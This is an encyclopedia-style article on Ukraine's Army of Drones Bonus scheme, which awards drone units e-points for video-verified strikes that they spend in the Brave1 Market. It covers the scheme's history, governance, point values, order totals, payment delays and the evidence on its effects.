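# Army of Drones Bonus: Ukraine's points-for-strikes scheme for drone units

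## Where the scheme came from and who runs it

Army of Drones Bonus is a Ukrainian government scheme that gives military units points, or e-points, when they can prove on video that they struck Russian soldiers or equipment. Units spend the points on drones and other gear in a state online marketplace, and the state pays the manufacturers.

The points belong to the unit, not to the soldier who flew the drone. Units use them to buy equipment that supplements central deliveries, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 many units got only about a fifth of their drones this way. Others relied on state deliveries and volunteers.

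### Drones at the front, and how units got them

Small drones came to dominate the front partly because they could substitute for artillery shells, which Ukraine was often short of. The main attack type is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a cheap machine that a pilot steers using its camera feed, usually into the target. Larger drones such as the Ukrainian Vampire drop bombs and return. Others only find targets, correct artillery fire and film the results. The Armed Forces of Ukraine say the Drone Line, a presidential drone programme, aims to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 km deep in which Russian troops cannot advance without losses.

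Fighting like this uses up drones very fast. An FPV drone is usually destroyed when it hits its target, and Russian jamming stops many others before they arrive. By spring 2025 Ukraine was making more than five million FPV drones a year, according to Euromaidan Press (*Politico: Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points*), but soldiers still wanted more.

The main official supply route was central procurement. *Shells, stalled contracts, and no armor for wounded* (Miroshnychenko, 2026) describes the procedure that was still usual in August 2026. The General Staff, the central planning staff of the armed forces, names a particular drone from a particular manufacturer, and the Defence Procurement Agency, the Ministry of Defence's buying arm, signs the contract. Units also had their own budgets and could deal directly with manufacturers, though many had little idea what was on sale.

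In the summer of 2022 the General Staff, the Ministry of Digital Transformation and UNITED24, the state's donation platform, started a programme called Army of Drones to raise donations and buy drones. It had raised UAH 755 million by the time the first purchases, including Polish-made FlyEye reconnaissance drones, left for the front, proslav.info reported. In another collection, UNITED24 and the Ukrainian bank Monobank raised UAH 64 million, which bought 40 Warmate attack drones, according to Ukrinform's *20 Warmate combat UAVs handed over to Ukrainian military*. This older programme did not award points.

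In March 2023 the Cabinet of Ministers also adopted a resolution to speed up the production and supply of Ukrainian drones, as reported in Fakty's *Cabinet of Ministers launches accelerated production of drones in Ukraine* (2023). The government still had to decide how to distribute the drones. If every unit receives a similar share, a crew in a quiet sector can have drones in store while a crew under daily assault runs out. A platoon commander told Kabachynskyi in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* that equal distribution could not keep up once the fighting intensified. A member of a less famous brigade told the same reporter that the scheme had freed its drone teams from crowdfunding, which tends to favour units with a following. Kabachynskyi was writing for UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet, and two interviews do not show how common such complaints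 were.

The scheme's designers wanted to send drones to the crews who used them best. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that they also wanted to shake up an old-style procurement bureaucracy that had been slow to recognise the importance of unmanned warfare. Another aim was to help the government learn which weapons work, using the footage that units must submit to earn points.

### The bodies and systems involved

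The Ministry of Digital Transformation (the digital ministry) is best known in Ukraine for Diia, an app for public services. It began coordinating defence innovation after Russia's full-scale invasion, starting with work such as supplying Starlink satellite links (ArmyInform, *Accounting Chamber: Brave1 grants accelerate technology development*, 2025). Mykhailo Fedorov led the ministry from 2019 until January 2026 and was the scheme's main public advocate.

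Brave1 is the government body that supports Ukrainian defence technology firms. The digital ministry started it in 2023 with the Ministry of Defence, the General Staff and other state bodies. It gives grants to developers and runs Brave1 Market, the online marketplace where units exchange e-points for equipment. Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a Marketplace of the Latest Technologies for the Ukrainian Military* quotes a speech in which Fedorov promised the marketplace would be "the Amazon for the military".

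DELTA is the military's digital battlefield-information system. Units upload their strike videos to it, and they also enter the marketplace through it.

DOT-Chain Defence is the state digital procurement system that handles delivery of the orders. The name comes from the Ukrainian initials of the State Logistics Operator, which built it and originally bought the army's non-lethal supplies. The Ministry of Defence merged that operator into the Defence Procurement Agency on 1 January 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes*. DOT-Chain Defence also carries orders from outside the scheme, so its totals cover more than the scheme. By November 2026 it had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items worth over UAH 100 billion, according to *Що потрібно бойовим підрозділам* (2026) in the Cabinet's newspaper, Урядовий кур’єр.

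Soldiers rarely use the official name and instead call the scheme *ye-baly* (є-бали). *Baly* means points, and the letter є, pronounced "ye", is used like the English "e-" in the names of Ukrainian digital services. Joined together, the two parts also form the past tense of a coarse Ukrainian verb for having sex. Ukrainian newspapers still use the word in headlines.

### When it started

Published accounts date the scheme's start anywhere from 2022 to 2025. The 2022 date is for the older Army of Drones, which the scheme was named after.

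The best evidence for when the scheme itself began comes from the digital ministry. When Fedorov announced a redesign on 10 July 2025, the ministry cited "more than 10 months of operation", according to UNN's *Drones, EW, and NRK for hit targets*. That puts the launch before 10 September 2024 and, if eleven months had not yet passed, after 10 August. Shevko's date, August 2024 "as a pilot", fits. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government page, uses October 2024 as the baseline for a comparison of Russian soldiers killed by drones, which suggests that officials were already counting by then.

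Kabachynskyi's "late 2024" is slightly imprecise. Two dev.ua articles give dates that are harder to reconcile with the ministry's count. *The military ordered drones and electronic warfare equipment* mentions a 2023 pilot, and *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program* gives a 2025 launch. The 2025 date probably comes from when the scheme became widely known. Politico told foreign readers on 29 April 2025 that Ukrainian crews were collecting points for kills, and UNITED24 Media, picking up the story, presented the scheme as a new initiative. By then it was at least seven months old, and about 90 percent of the army's drone units were taking part.

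### The rebuilding of summer 2025

At first, the scheme ran in monthly rounds. Units uploaded videos for checking by staff from the digital ministry and the State Special Communications Service, the government's secure-communications agency. A unit's points total for the month determined which drones it could choose. Some units waited months for delivery.

In the summer of 2025 the Cabinet adopted a resolution that changed most of these arrangements, as dev.ua's *e-points 2.0* describes. Brave1 took over checking strikes. An authorised person in each unit could now log in to Brave1 Market through DELTA, see the unit's balance and order from the catalogue. The catalogue expanded to include ground robots, electronic warfare equipment, "codified" drones (models the military has formally registered for supply) and FPV drones that had not yet been registered. Only manufacturers that the Defence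 Procurement Agency had vetted and had framework agreements with could sell for points. Each order passed automatically into DOT-Chain Defence, where the agency signed the contract, paid and arranged delivery.

Units could order under the new rules from August, using points from June and older unspent ones. Litnarovych and Frolova, in *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System*, reported that Fedorov promised orders would now take a few weeks. The Defence Procurement Agency, in *UAH 266 Million Worth of Equipment Delivered Through the Army of Drones* (2025), counts deliveries from 4 August. The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade was the first unit to receive drones through the marketplace, six days after ordering, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. By 25 August orders had passed UAH 1 billion, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine announced in *Military units have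 ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025).

The redesign left two ministries in charge of different parts of the scheme. Fedorov said in July that the digital ministry would continue to set policy while the Defence Procurement Agency handled buying and supply. According to the Ministry of Defence's guide for units, the digital ministry and Brave1 are responsible for everything up to the point where a unit confirms its purchase, and the agency is responsible for everything from there to payment. On 22 September 2025, the Cabinet moved just over UAH 2 billion of unspent "military tax" (income tax on the pay of soldiers and police) into the scheme through the Ministry of Defence's budget, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence*.

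### Fedorov's move to defence, and his dismissal

Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026. UNITED24 Media listed the points system among his achievements when it introduced him in the new post. Publicly, control of the scheme moved with him. Early descriptions came mostly from the digital ministry, but in 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced new ways to earn points and quoted Fedorov as its minister.

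Brave1 did not move at the same time. In May 2026 the acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, said the government was discussing its transfer to the Ministry of Defence, and dev.ua's *We are ready to transfer to them everything related to defense innovations* noted that it formally remained with the digital ministry. A few weeks later Brave1's chief executive, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, told dev.ua in *Sooner or later it will happen* that Brave1 is a separate legal entity and that the transfer would change "only a budget line".

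Fedorov was defence minister for six months. In July 2026 the prime minister resigned at President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's request, which dissolved the cabinet, and on 15 July Zelenskyy announced that Fedorov would not be in the next one. The next day, parliament approved a new government under Serhiy Koretsky with the defence post vacant (Sukhanych, 2026, *Ukraine's Parliament Backs New 16-Member Government Under Prime Minister Koretsky*). Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities.

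Zelenskyy said he removed Fedorov because relations between Fedorov and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had broken down. He said he had wanted unity and, without it, had to choose "either one side or the other" (Dickinson, 2026, *Ukraine’s tech-savvy defense minister ousted in clash with army old guard*). Officials also complained that mobilisation reform was slow. Fedorov replied that Syrskyi and the General Staff had sabotaged that reform, suppressed initiative at lower levels and distributed weapons unfairly among units, and that Syrskyi had demanded his removal.

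Outside analysts looked for other motives. In *Zelensky vs Fedorov*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Nieczypor (2026) points to arms makers and officers who stood to lose from cleaner procurement, and to a president worried about a popular rival. The rivalry theory is plausible, but some of the polling evidence for it is shaky. Nieczypor puts public trust in Fedorov at 50 percent, ahead of Zelenskyy. Chatham House's *How the dismissal of Ukraine’s popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy* (2026) gives the same figure for Fedorov, from the same polling institute, but puts trust in Zelenskyy at 61 to 62 percent.

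Nieczypor, Dickinson and Chatham House all describe the quarrel without mentioning the points scheme, but the idea behind the scheme was certainly at issue. Fedorov wanted to judge military operations exclusively by data from DELTA and similar systems, and the military leadership regarded this as interference. Critics said he was handing the assessment of combat to algorithms that missed the realities of the battlefield. He also wanted each battalion's performance figures to influence who got resources, which is close to what Army of Drones Bonus already does with drones.

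Procurement is a more direct link. According to Nieczypor, a change in March 2026 confined the General Staff to writing technical specifications for drones, while recorded combat performance decided which model the state bought. Orders placed with e-points feed the same process, since the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* lists information from the scheme among the data that shape central purchasing. If so, the scheme was helping to supply evidence for a reform that reduced the General Staff's influence. How far that reform had got is uncertain, since Miroshnychenko found in August that the General Staff was still naming products in most purchases.

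The dispute was over how much such data should be used in other decisions. The General Staff does not appear to have opposed the scheme itself. Syrskyi had led monthly meetings with drone commanders that included debate over the value of targets, and one of those meetings led to a change in the points.

### Who is responsible now

Within a week of choosing Syrskyi over Fedorov, with the protests continuing, Zelenskyy replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi, whom many saw as an ally of Fedorov. Drapatyi was still commander-in-chief on 6 December 2026, when Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*, reported on his press conference. Yevhenii Khmara, until then acting head of the security service, became interim defence minister. The law requires a civilian minister, so he had to leave active duty before he could be appointed permanently (Novikov, 2026, *Ukraine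 fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up*). Parliament confirmed him on 19 August with 312 votes, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced.

The Ministry of Defence is now in charge of the scheme in practice. РБК-Україна's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів"* reports that the ministry announced the latest change, extra points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones, on 4 December 2026. The 2025 arrangement gave policy to the digital ministry and purchasing to the Defence Procurement Agency, and it is unclear whether any legal act has since moved the policy role to the Ministry of Defence. Brave1, which checks the strikes and runs the marketplace, was still formally under the digital ministry at the end of June. dev.ua's *Oleksandr Bornyakov headed the Supervisory Board of the Brave1 cluster* reports that Bornyakov,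 who has since left the digital ministry, became chairman of that board in August. As far as published records show, Khmara is still defence minister in December 2026.

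## How a filmed strike becomes points, and points become equipment

In April 2026 the Spartan Brigade, an assault unit of Ukraine's National Guard, killed a Russian soldier in a field in eastern Ukraine and sent the government two videos of the strike as its claim for e-points. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* describes both videos, which the newspaper could not independently verify. In the first, filmed by the attack drone, the soldier notices the drone when it is almost on him, throws up his hands and starts to run, and the picture cuts out. In the second, a surveillance drone zooms in on his motionless body.

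### Checking the claim

The Post reported in May 2026 that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. One reason is that an FPV drone's camera is destroyed with the drone, so its footage ends before it can show what the explosion did. Another drone has to stay overhead to film the result, and a crew without one will struggle to earn points even for accurate strikes.

The unit uploads its footage to DELTA, and reviewers at Brave1 check it. If they accept the claim, the strike counts as a verified hit and the points go to the unit's balance.

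According to Digital State UA, units reported eliminating more than 18,000 Russian soldiers with drones in September 2025, and video in DELTA confirmed every case. That is about 600 cases a day for reviewers to check, not counting strikes on tanks, guns or trucks. Neither that page nor the digital ministry's August 2025 outline of the process gives the number of reviewers, the share of claims they reject, or any way for a unit to appeal.

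The same two descriptions leave out how reviewers settle rival claims to one target. These are likely because drones from neighbouring units can reach the same road or treeline, and one crew may finish off a tank that another has stopped. In autumn 2025 a damaged tank reportedly earned 20 points and a destroyed one 40. Those figures do not show whether the crew that finished off the tank would get the full 40, the remaining 20, or a share agreed with the first crew.

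### What a strike was worth in autumn 2025

The Post reported that the government keeps the current point values classified. In 2025, however, Fedorov wrote on social media that an infantryman was worth 12 points. The Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), a legal analysis published at the US military academy at West Point, collects values that had appeared in the press. The table gives them as reported in autumn 2025.

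| Target | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Wounded | 8 |
| Soldier | Killed | 12 |
| Soldier | Captured with a drone's help | 120 |
| Drone operator | Wounded | 15 |
| Drone operator | Killed | 25 |
| Tank | Damaged | 20 |
| Tank | Destroyed | 40 |
| Mobile rocket launcher | Destroyed | Up to 70 |

Official statements indirectly support some of these figures. Digital State UA says a capture earns ten times as much as a kill, which matches the figures of 120 and 12 points. The Post's report that drone pilots were worth twice as much as infantrymen fits the figures of 25 and 12, though it dates from six months later.

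Officials still publish ratios of this kind. In December 2026 the Ministry of Defence added jet-powered attack drones to the list of targets and announced that shooting one down would earn five times as many points as shooting down an ordinary piston-engined Shahed, РБК-Україна reported. Outsiders can see which targets the ministry values most, but they cannot work out how much equipment a given strike now earns.

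### What the points buy

The shop also sets its prices in points, so it is possible to calculate what points bought in 2025. The Lieber Institute puts a basic FPV kamikaze drone at 1.3 points and a Vampire at 43, so one Vampire cost about as much as 33 FPV drones.

At those prices, destroying a tank earned enough points for 30 FPV drones, with one point left over, but three points too few for a Vampire. Killing an infantryman earned enough for nine FPV drones. Taking a prisoner earned enough for 92, or for two Vampires and 26 FPV drones. A crew could therefore use roughly nine FPV drones for each soldier it killed and replace them all with the points it earned, provided that reviewers accepted every claim.

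Lieber Institute reports that a drone unit exchanged about 25,000 points, earned in May 2025, for 600 Vampires, or just under 42 points each. At 43 points each, the order would have cost 25,800 points, and rounding could easily account for the difference. The unit earned those points before the scheme was rebuilt in August 2025, so if the 43-point price dates from after that, the new rules hardly changed what a Vampire cost. The same unit had previously used points to get 500 drones for daytime flying, 500 for night flying, 100 Vampires and 40 reconnaissance drones.

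The shop, Brave1 Market, offered more than 1,100 products for e-points by August 2026, according to Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд*. In the first months after the rebuilding, units ordered FPV drones, heavy bombers, reconnaissance drones and electronic warfare equipment. The new rules had also provided for ground robots, but Fedorov did not announce that units could exchange points for them until 27 October 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Army of Ukraine to be able to exchange e-Points for robotic complexes* (2025). These robots carry ammunition and cargo and bring back the wounded, which spares soldiers some of the most dangerous trips at the front. By September 2026 the shop also offered components, according to h.ua's *Міноборони підтвердило затримки оплат виробникам* (2026).

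The scheme deliberately borrows its points, running balance and shop from video games. According to the Lieber Institute, this is meant to spur competition among soldiers.

In the current version of the scheme, a unit can order an item once it has enough points, without having to outscore other units. Brave1's chief executive, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, told the Post, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The Post calls the scheme a competition with prizes for high scorers, which fits the original monthly rounds better. Units still compete indirectly, because all their orders draw on limited public money.

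### From the order to the payment

The unit never handles that money. Once an order has gone through DOT-Chain Defence, the manufacturer sends the goods directly to the unit, and the Defence Procurement Agency pays afterwards. The unit spends 43 points on a Vampire, but the state pays for it in hryvnias, and the manufacturer carries the cost until the state pays.

The scheme is much smaller than central supply and runs alongside it, so a unit with no points would still get drones. Delo.ua reports that state buyers signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Units' e-point orders between August 2025 and September 2026 total less than a sixth of that sum. The comparison is rough because the larger figure may include some of the scheme's own contracts.

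### How much units have ordered

The Ukrainian government has published running totals since the scheme was rebuilt. The table uses figures from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, Interfax-Ukraine, Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн* and РБК-Україна's *У Раді та Міноборони відповіли* (2026). Each row gives the total since August 2025.

| Date | Items ordered | Value ordered (UAH) | Value delivered (UAH) | Units taking part |
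|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 22,000 | Over 1 billion | Over 266 million | Not given |
| 27 October 2025 | About 100,000 | Over 5 billion | Not given; over half the goods | Over 200 |
| June 2026 | Not given | Over 33 billion | Not given | Over 400 |
| September 2026 | Over 750,000 | Over 51.9 billion | Nearly 40 billion | Over 400 |

The September total was worth roughly $1.2 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Orders had passed $1 billion by the end of Brave1 Market's first year, according to the Ukrainian cabinet's *Військові зробили замовлень на $1 мільярд за рік роботи Brave1 Market*.

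Growth came partly from more units joining and partly from larger orders. The biggest single order in the first three months was for almost UAH 100 million. In June 2026 units ordered a record of more than UAH 5 billion worth of equipment, according to *News e-points*, a page of summaries on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net. That was about as much as in the first three months combined. About 95 percent of drone units had already joined earlier in the year, so few were left to add by June.

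The average price per item (total value divided by number of items) also rose, from about UAH 45,000 in August 2025 to UAH 50,000 that October and UAH 69,000 in September 2026. The totals alone don't show whether units moved towards more expensive goods, such as ground robots, or manufacturers raised their prices.

In August 2025 the digital ministry said that deliveries took 10 days on average and that the fastest took five. A year later Delo.ua reported about seven days, and in September 2026 the Ministry of Defence gave 7 to 10. Both 2026 figures cover only goods that the manufacturer already had in stock.

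The order totals suggest that many items took far longer than 10 days to arrive. In September 2026, orders worth about UAH 12 billion had not arrived. Units had been ordering roughly UAH 6 billion worth a month since June, so the backlog equalled about two months of orders. If everything had arrived within 10 days, the backlog would have been nearer UAH 2 billion. Some manufacturers probably had to build the items after selling them. Others may have slowed down because the state had stopped paying them on time.

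### The late payments of September 2026

On 11 September 2026 Ihor Fedirko, executive director of the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, said that manufacturers could not get paid for equipment they had supplied for e-points, and that the problem affected all deliveries under the scheme. According to ZN.ua's *«Е-бали» зависли* (2026), the state owed individual companies between UAH 24 million and hundreds of millions. Most of these companies were not among the largest, which could survive a gap of a million or two dollars. Smaller ones needed the money for wages, components and the next batch of drones, and some were already having trouble paying their staff.

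Fedirko blamed a change in budget law. Part of the scheme's funding comes from the military tax, of which the Ministry of Defence receives 60 percent, the State Special Communications Service 30 percent, and military units the remaining 10 percent automatically. Parliament kept those shares when it amended the 2026 budget in June, but from 24 June the ministry and the communications service had to agree the general purposes of their spending with parliament's committee on national security, defence and intelligence. The law set no deadline for the committee to answer. Fedirko found it ironic that a law meant to raise security and defence funding by UAH 1.56 trillion had also added another round of approvals.

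Accounts differed on who had held up the approval. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, said the committee had in effect blocked the payments, UNN reported. The committee replied that it does not approve individual contracts or payments, and that it had repeatedly urged the ministry's leaders to send the necessary documents. The ministry's letter, signed by First Deputy Minister Oleksii Vyskub, arrived on 10 September, more than two and a half months after the rule took effect. The committee promised to consider it as a priority at its next meeting.

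The Ministry of Defence gave different reasons. It called the delays "technical" and attributed them to a plan to refinance the scheme with European Union loans, which required extra procedures, and to planned changes in the points system. It said it had funding for the scheme until the end of the year and would pay for everything already delivered.

The committee's account is the most specific and is damaging to the ministry. If the letter arrived on 10 September, the committee had no request to approve for most of the summer, and Bezuhla's accusation does not explain the delay before then. More than one minister would then share the blame, because the new rule took effect three weeks before Zelenskyy announced Fedorov's removal, and the ministry still had not sent the letter when parliament confirmed Khmara in August.

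If Fedirko was right that all deliveries were affected, however, the missing approval cannot be the full explanation. The committee also pointed out that some of the scheme's money comes from other parts of the ministry's budget, which do not need its consent, so something else must have held up those payments. The move to EU loans is a plausible cause. The planned changes to the points are a less likely one, because changing what future strikes earn has no obvious effect on bills for drones already at the front.

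Nobody involved gave a total for the debt, which was for some of the nearly UAH 40 billion worth of equipment that units had already received. It did not include the UAH 12 billion gap between orders and deliveries, because the state did not yet owe money for undelivered goods.

The scheme kept running through the autumn. The ministry published its strike figures for September, and the new points for jet-powered drones followed on 4 December. It remains unclear whether the committee gave its approval and whether the manufacturers have received all the money they were owed. The ministry's assurance ran to the end of 2026, so the deadline had not yet passed in early December.

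## Changing the point values, and what is known of the results

Officials use the point values to steer units towards the targets they most want hit. When a target starts to earn more points, crews can respond without waiting for a new order. *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare* (Shuster, 2025) describes Fedorov setting the values in consultation with military leaders. Brave1's staff can also raise values to meet particular threats in different areas, according to Taipei Times (2025).

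### How the values have changed

Killing a Russian infantryman earned 2 points when the scheme began in August 2024, and later 6. *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025), a New York Times article, dates that increase to October 2024, but Fedorov told Shuster in spring 2025 that he had raised the value from 4 a few weeks earlier. The value may have risen in two steps that other accounts report as one.

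The next increase, to 12 points, is easier to date. Digital State UA and *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) both put it in September 2025. The New York Times article gives May, but in July Brave1 was still quoting 6 points to the BBC for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Hrytsenyuk told The Washington Post that Russian forces had pulled their equipment back from the front because drones were destroying it so quickly, and that they now relied on small groups of infantry slipping through Ukrainian lines.

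Officials had already raised the value of Russian drone pilots. In June 2025 Robert Brovdi, the new commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, announced 25 points for killing a pilot and 15 for wounding one. Low (2025), reposting a Business Insider report, adds that the value of destroying a tank fell from 40 points to 8, and that of a rocket launcher from as many as 50 to no more than 10. Brovdi wanted crews to focus on personnel because the crews were not clearing Russian infantry quickly enough.

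It is unclear whether the cut for tanks lasted. In August, a battalion commander with the call sign Condor still gave the value as 8 points in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills* (2025). But Brave1 had told the BBC in July that a tank earned 40, and newspapers printed 40 in the autumn. Either officials reversed the cut or an old figure stayed in circulation.

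In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced that units would earn twice as many points for a strike on a Russian drone pilot as for one on an infantryman, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. The figures published in autumn 2025 already showed about that ratio, with 25 points for a pilot and 12 for an infantryman. In June 2025 a pilot had been worth about four times as much as an infantryman, but the September increase for infantry halved that ratio. Unless the classified values had changed in the meantime, the April announcement changed little for strikes, but units could now earn reconnaissance points for finding drone crews at any distance from the front.

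The tenfold reward for prisoners, whom Ukraine can exchange for its own captured soldiers, was in place by July 2025. If the multiplier stayed the same, the September increase raised the reward for a capture from 60 points to 120.

The scheme also began to reward work other than drone strikes. According to *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the scheme first added reconnaissance and missions by ground robots, and then snipers, army aviation and mobile fire groups, which are small teams that shoot down drones. The second expansion, which Laichter dates to March 2026, also added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, meant to help good tactics spread. By April, units could earn points for logistics, laying mines and evacuating the wounded.

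After Russia launched more than 4,000 attack drones in August 2025, Fedorov raised the reward for shooting them down. Anti-aircraft missiles often cost far more than the drones they destroy, and Fedorov told Shuster that he wanted to create an incentive to build cheap interceptor drones.

The fivefold reward for jet-powered drones, introduced in December 2026, goes to short-range air defence units that shoot down a Geran-4 or Geran-5. Militarnyi's *Russia Has Quintupled Use of Jet-Powered Drones Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russia used five times as many jet-powered drones in July as in June, so the reward came more than four months after the surge.

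### What a higher value does to a unit's sums

The price of 1.3 points for a basic FPV drone comes from Brovdi's announcement. According to the Censor.net report *Eliminating enemy drone pilots to become priority for Unmanned Systems Forces*, the 25 points awarded for killing a drone pilot would buy 19 standard FPV drones or five with thermal cameras, so a thermal drone cost about 5 points.

A drone breaks even, on average, when its chance of a kill multiplied by the points for that kill equals its price in points. A standard drone costs 1.3 points, so it breaks even at a 22 percent success rate when killing an infantryman earns 6 points, and at 11 percent when it earns 12. The table applies the same calculation to other point values, using 2025 prices throughout.

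| Points for the kill | Break-even rate, standard FPV drone | Break-even rate, thermal FPV drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (infantryman at launch) | 65% | Cannot break even |
| 6 (infantryman by spring 2025) | 22% | 83% |
| 12 (infantryman from September 2025) | 11% | 42% |
| 25 (drone pilot from June 2025) | 5% | 20% |

Doubling the value of an infantry kill from 6 points to 12 made the biggest practical difference for thermal drones. At 6 points, a crew hunting infantry at night would almost never have recovered the cost of its drones. At 12, it could do so if slightly more than two in every five drones made a kill.

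Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, told The New York Times that Ukraine needs at least two attack drones for every Russian infantryman. Two standard drones cost 2.6 points and a kill earns 12, so a crew that used two drones per kill could replace both and buy seven more.

The calculation leaves out the crew, their vehicle and the surveillance drone that films the result. It also assumes that reviewers accept every claim and that every successful strike kills, although wounding a soldier earns fewer points.

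Other omissions make the incentive look weaker than it is. A kill with a donated or centrally supplied drone earns 12 points, even though the unit spent no points on the drone. The state still has to pay for whatever the unit orders next. As early as April 2025, Fedorov said units were killing so quickly that Ukraine could not deliver new drones in time, Euromaidan Press reported.

### What officials say the scheme has achieved

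Fedorov claims that the increase to 6 points doubled the number of Russian soldiers killed in a single month. The government has not published the monthly figures needed to check this.

Later figures are more specific, but they do not all count the same thing. Digital State UA reports more than 18,000 enemy combatants "eliminated" in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. Mezha's *Ukrainian drones increased the destruction of Russian targets by 10.8%* quotes Syrskyi's figure for the same month, 18,159 soldiers "hit or killed". The two figures almost certainly cover the same people, so "eliminated" includes the wounded.

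When he presented awards to drone units in January 2026, Zelenskyy said that drones had struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that Ukrainian units had "neutralized" 35,000 Russians that December (website of the President of Ukraine, 2026).

| Period | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About June 2025 | 18,000 to 22,000 a month | "Verified eliminations" of soldiers | Brovdi |
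| September 2025 | 18,159 | Soldiers hit or killed by drones | Syrskyi |
| September 2025 | 66,500 | Targets of all kinds hit by drones | Syrskyi |
| December 2025 | 35,000 | Soldiers "neutralized" | Zelenskyy |
| Whole of 2025 | Nearly 820,000 | Targets of all kinds struck by drones | Zelenskyy |
| April 2026 | Over 35,200 | Soldiers incapacitated or killed by drones | Defence officials, to The Washington Post |

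Brovdi's figure makes the doubling between October 2024 and September 2025 less impressive. If verified eliminations had already reached 18,000 to 22,000 a month in June, they did not grow over the summer. Syrskyi's September total was 23 percent higher than August's, which implies only about 14,800 in August. Either the number fell after June or Brovdi was counting more than drone strikes.

Nearly all the later growth came between September and December 2025, when the monthly total almost doubled. Some of that growth may reflect a change in what officials counted, because Zelenskyy did not say that drones accounted for all 35,000. By April the total was barely higher than in December.

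The count of 820,000 targets is a poor measure of the scheme's success, because crews would have carried out many of those strikes even without points. Mills, in *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine*, notes that the government describes the programme as "delivering results" and reports that video confirmed the strikes.

### Did the points cause the rise?

Drones hit 23 percent more soldiers in September 2025, the month the value of a soldier doubled, than in August, which is consistent with the change having an effect. If Syrskyi's 66,500 targets include the soldiers, hits on everything else rose by only about 7 percent. "You get the most points for infantry, so everyone is focusing on destroying manpower," a pilot with the call sign Rubik said that month, as quoted by Taipei Times.

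But officials raised the points for hitting soldiers because Russia was sending more small infantry groups forward. Even if the points had stayed the same, crews would have had more soldiers and fewer vehicles to hit, so hits on soldiers would probably have risen.

The season could also explain part of the rise up to December, since Russian losses tend to increase in autumn and winter, when there is less foliage to hide in. It does not explain why April was just as deadly, though Russia had begun a spring offensive by then.

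New participants could have contributed to the doubling since October 2024, when the scheme was only about two months old and some leading drone units were refusing to join. They cannot explain much of the increase after September 2025, because most units had already joined by then. Shevko counted over 420 participating drone units in June 2025, about 90 percent of the total, and a month later Litnarovych and Frolova reported more than 400 units and a share of 95 percent. The lower figure of just over 200 in October 2025 probably covers only units that had ordered through the new marketplace.

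Crews may also have had more drones. The scheme supplied some of them, so it accounts for part of any resulting increase in hits, but central deliveries and donations would increase hits too. Some crews also had a financial incentive. Maksym Bohachuk, known as Condor, said that operators regularly receive money for destroyed equipment, according to ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026). Whether they get it depends on their unit's command.

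The scheme gives crews a reason to film and report hits that they might once have left unrecorded, so verified hits can rise even if the number of Russians hit stays the same. The video requirement also makes it harder to invent strikes. The founder of one drone unit praised the scheme to Shuster for preventing units from falsifying their reports to the high command.

Judging by Rubik's account and the September figures, the scheme probably influenced which targets crews chose. There is much less evidence that it increased the total damage to Russian forces, and no published figure for the size of any increase.

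A fair test would compare similar units in the same sector over the same weeks, with different point values for the same target. It would count hits per drone flown and per target available, using footage that units had to submit whether or not it earned points. Comparing members with non-members no longer works because almost every drone unit has joined. Brave1 could introduce a new value in some areas a month before others, since its staff can already vary the points.

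The reward for jet-powered drones offers another way to test whether points affect results. Air defence forces can estimate how many jet-powered and ordinary drones enter Ukrainian airspace without relying on claims for points. If the share of jet-powered drones shot down rises after December 2026 and the share of ordinary ones does not, the points may be part of the reason, though better interceptors could produce the same result.

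### What outside analysts make of the losses

The analysts The Washington Post consulted in May 2026 assessed Russian losses, not the effect of the points. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, said that Ukraine's reports do not separate the dead from the wounded. It is also unclear how many of the wounded return to the front. Kastehelmi could not confirm the exact losses but thought the trend was "in the right direction" for Ukraine.

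Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Russia could not build up reserves at this rate of loss and had put off expanding its forces so that it could replace casualties. But he thought that killing infantry would not be enough to win the war, and that Ukraine also needed to regain its superiority in drones and strike further behind the front.

Franz-Stefan Gady, of the Center for a New American Security, thought it reasonable to estimate that Russia was losing more men than it recruited. But he expected it to have enough soldiers to continue, with its forces staying about the same size.

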